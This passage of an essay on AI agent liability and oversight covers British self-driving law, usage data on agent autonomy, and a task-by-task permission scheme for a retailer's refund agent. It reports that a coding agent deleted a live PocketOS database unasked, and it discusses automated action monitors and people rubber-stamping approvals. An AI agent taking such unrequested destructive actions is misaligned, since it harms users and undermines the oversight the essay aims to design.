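Interface takes British law on self-driving vehicles as its model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives itself. Responsibility for the driving passes to the company designated in the vehicle's authorization. If the vehicle signals the person to take over and gives them enough time, responsibility returns to them. A 2018 statute requires the insurer to compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

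The rule makes sense for someone who gets into a finished car and presses a button, because they cannot change how it brakes and a regulator has approved it to drive itself. The florist with the sealed bookkeeping product is in a similar position, except that no regulator has approved it. Interface concludes that without such approval, users must choose AI agents more carefully, and developers must give them better safety information.

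The British rule is a poor argument for moving the retailer's liability to the vendor, because the retailer is more like a passenger who could tell the car to ignore red lights.

Two features of the British system would still work for AI agents. First, everybody knows before an accident which company is responsible for the driving, so the victim doesn't have to find out who controlled what. Second, a person takes back responsibility only after a clear request to take control and enough time to react. An employee who gets a fraud report with no evidence attached and ten seconds to approve it has not had a fair chance to take over. When Interface wrote in April 2025, there was little evidence on how well the Act works in practice because the vehicles it covers were not yet on British roads.

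### How much autonomy users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving any individual action in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user.)

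Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced ones let the software run and intervene when something looks wrong. That is plausible, although The Decoder pointed out that interruptions rose only modestly. Experienced users still let more than 90 percent of turns finish without interrupting.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by AI agents that its business customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest ones (87 percent). These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and could not detect checks that happened outside the data. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an AI agent that takes 200,000 actions a month would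 take 1,600 irreversible ones.

By the summer, software was approving much of what agents did. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, and it announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. A second model examines each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Cursor, which makes the coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database, has a similar feature. Cursor reports that its check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of conversations.

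Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's business data involved software engineering, where the person supervising often suffers directly from mistakes. For example, a programmer who lets an AI agent delete the wrong files loses their own work. Programmers' habits are a poor guide to how much autonomy a refund agent should have, because the retailer's employee loses nothing when a stranger's payments stop.

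### Setting permissions task by task

A deployer can choose an AI agent's permissions by asking, for each action the agent can take, whether someone can undo it, whether it affects outsiders, how large the loss could be, and how easily a person can check it. These questions should cover everything the agent has access to, not just the tasks in its instructions. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database without being asked to, so a list of its assigned tasks would not have included that action.

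The third and fourth questions lead to the rule that a check is worth doing if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose the original, larger retailer's refund agent wrongly pays 2 percent of refunds, and an employee who checks them catches 80 percent of these mistakes. Each check saves an average of 1.6 percent of the refund. A check takes six minutes of the employee's time, which costs $2, so it is worth doing for refunds above $125.

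| What the refund agent can do | Can the retailer undo it? | Who might lose, and how much | Ease of checking | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order and delivery records | Not if private data leaks | Customers; varies | Easy, from the log | Alone, but only for the open case |
| Explain the refund policy | Yes, unless the customer has relied on it | The customer; the price of a purchase | Easy | Alone, with a weekly sample |
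| Refuse a refund | Yes | The customer; the price of the goods | Fairly easy | Alone, but the customer can ask for a person |
| Pay up to $125 | Rarely | The retailer; $125 | Fairly easy | Alone, with a sample and a daily limit |
| Pay $125 to $500 | Rarely | The retailer; $500 | Fairly easy | An employee approves |
| Report suspected fraud | Only partly | The customer; $40,000 or more | Takes a few minutes with the records | The agent drafts, and an employee sends |
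| Change its own permissions or log | Perhaps not | Anyone; no clear limit | Hard | Blocked |

The daily limit is necessary because a cap on each refund does not stop the same mistake from happening hundreds of times. If the agent normally pays about 330 refunds a day, averaging $60, it pays out around $20,000. The retailer could have the payment system stop it at $25,000 until someone has checked why the total is so high. Without the limit, a fraudster who found wording that always got a refund approved could take $500 a thousand times, or half a million dollars.

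Fraud reports need approval mainly because of the second question. A retailer that considered only its own losses would worry about refunds and let the reports go out unchecked, since a false report costs it little unless somebody sues. At the rate in the retailer's test, the agent would send 250 reports a month. Checking them all at $2 each would cost $500, a small part of the $15,000 the retailer saves each month by using the agent.

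Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard seems to require approval for every step that affects an outsider, which would be much more expensive. Every refund decision affects a customer, so an employee would have to check all 10,000 cases. That would cost $20,000 a month, as much as having clerks do the work, and the retailer would still be paying for the agent.

A deployer can sometimes change the answer to the first question instead of adding an approval. If the retailer holds each fraud report for a day and tells the customer about it, she can object before it reaches the payment network. But this also warns real fraudsters, so it makes more sense for a disputed refund than for a stolen card.

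The retailer should write down the reason for each setting and record every later change, with the date, the evidence and the name of the person who approved it. Suppose it wants to let fraud reports go out unchecked once fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. Even if employees find no mistakes, they need to check about 3,000 reports to conclude this with the usual 95 percent confidence. At 250 reports a month, this takes a year, and they have to start again after a major model update. The retailer should be much quicker to tighten the setting than to loosen it, because one confirmed false report is enough to show that something is wrong.

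### What the worker tests add to the procedure

Very little of this procedure comes from the tests for employees and contractors. The closest connection is to two of the Restatement's factors, how much skill the job takes and whether people who do it usually have a supervisor. Based on these factors, a sensible starting point is to give the AI agent no more freedom than a new clerk would have. If a clerk needed a manager's signature to accuse a customer of fraud, the retailer should have a good reason for letting software do it alone.

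A new clerk who misunderstands the policy might get thirty cases wrong before someone notices, while the agent can get thousands wrong in the same time. The comparison with a clerk therefore can't be used to set the agent's daily limit. The control test also covers who can set the permissions, which helps identify the company that should follow the procedure.

The questions about reversibility and the size of the loss come from negligence law and engineering. None of the three worker tests includes them. A courier's status as an employee or contractor doesn't depend on whether he carries letters or explosives. Ease of checking is only indirectly related to the tests. According to Sykes, the factors about skill, tools and separate businesses matter partly because they indicate whether a hirer understands the work well enough to supervise it.

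The economic reality test and the ABC test are even less useful for deciding how much autonomy to give the refund agent. They can help show who profits from the agent and whose business it is part of, but those answers are the same whether the agent reports fraud on its own or waits for approval.

### When approvals become routine clicks

One objection is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task that included a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

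The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. People mostly chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

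With such a low success rate, review would cost more than it saves in the smaller retailer's example. The calculation assumed that the clerk catches 80 percent of harmful reports. If the clerk caught only 13.6 percent, review would prevent $272 of expected harm a year and cost $600. The clerk has to catch at least 30 percent for review to cover its cost.

This is a reason to ask for fewer approvals and make each one easier to judge. The same users who approved nearly every individual action rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Plans come up less often and give people something to think about. A fraud report can be more like a plan if the employee sees the delivery record, the customer's messages and the reason for the accusation on one page. If the program that rejects incomplete reports runs first, the employee sees only the reports that need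 judgment.

The retailer can also measure whether its employees are paying attention. It could mix 20 deliberately false reports into the year's 300, and make sure that none of them can reach the payment network. If the clerk catches 16, the assumption of 80 percent looks reasonable. If the clerk catches only three, the retailer knows that the approval step is not working and that it can no longer reasonably rely on it. It should then change the process or stop sending fraud reports.
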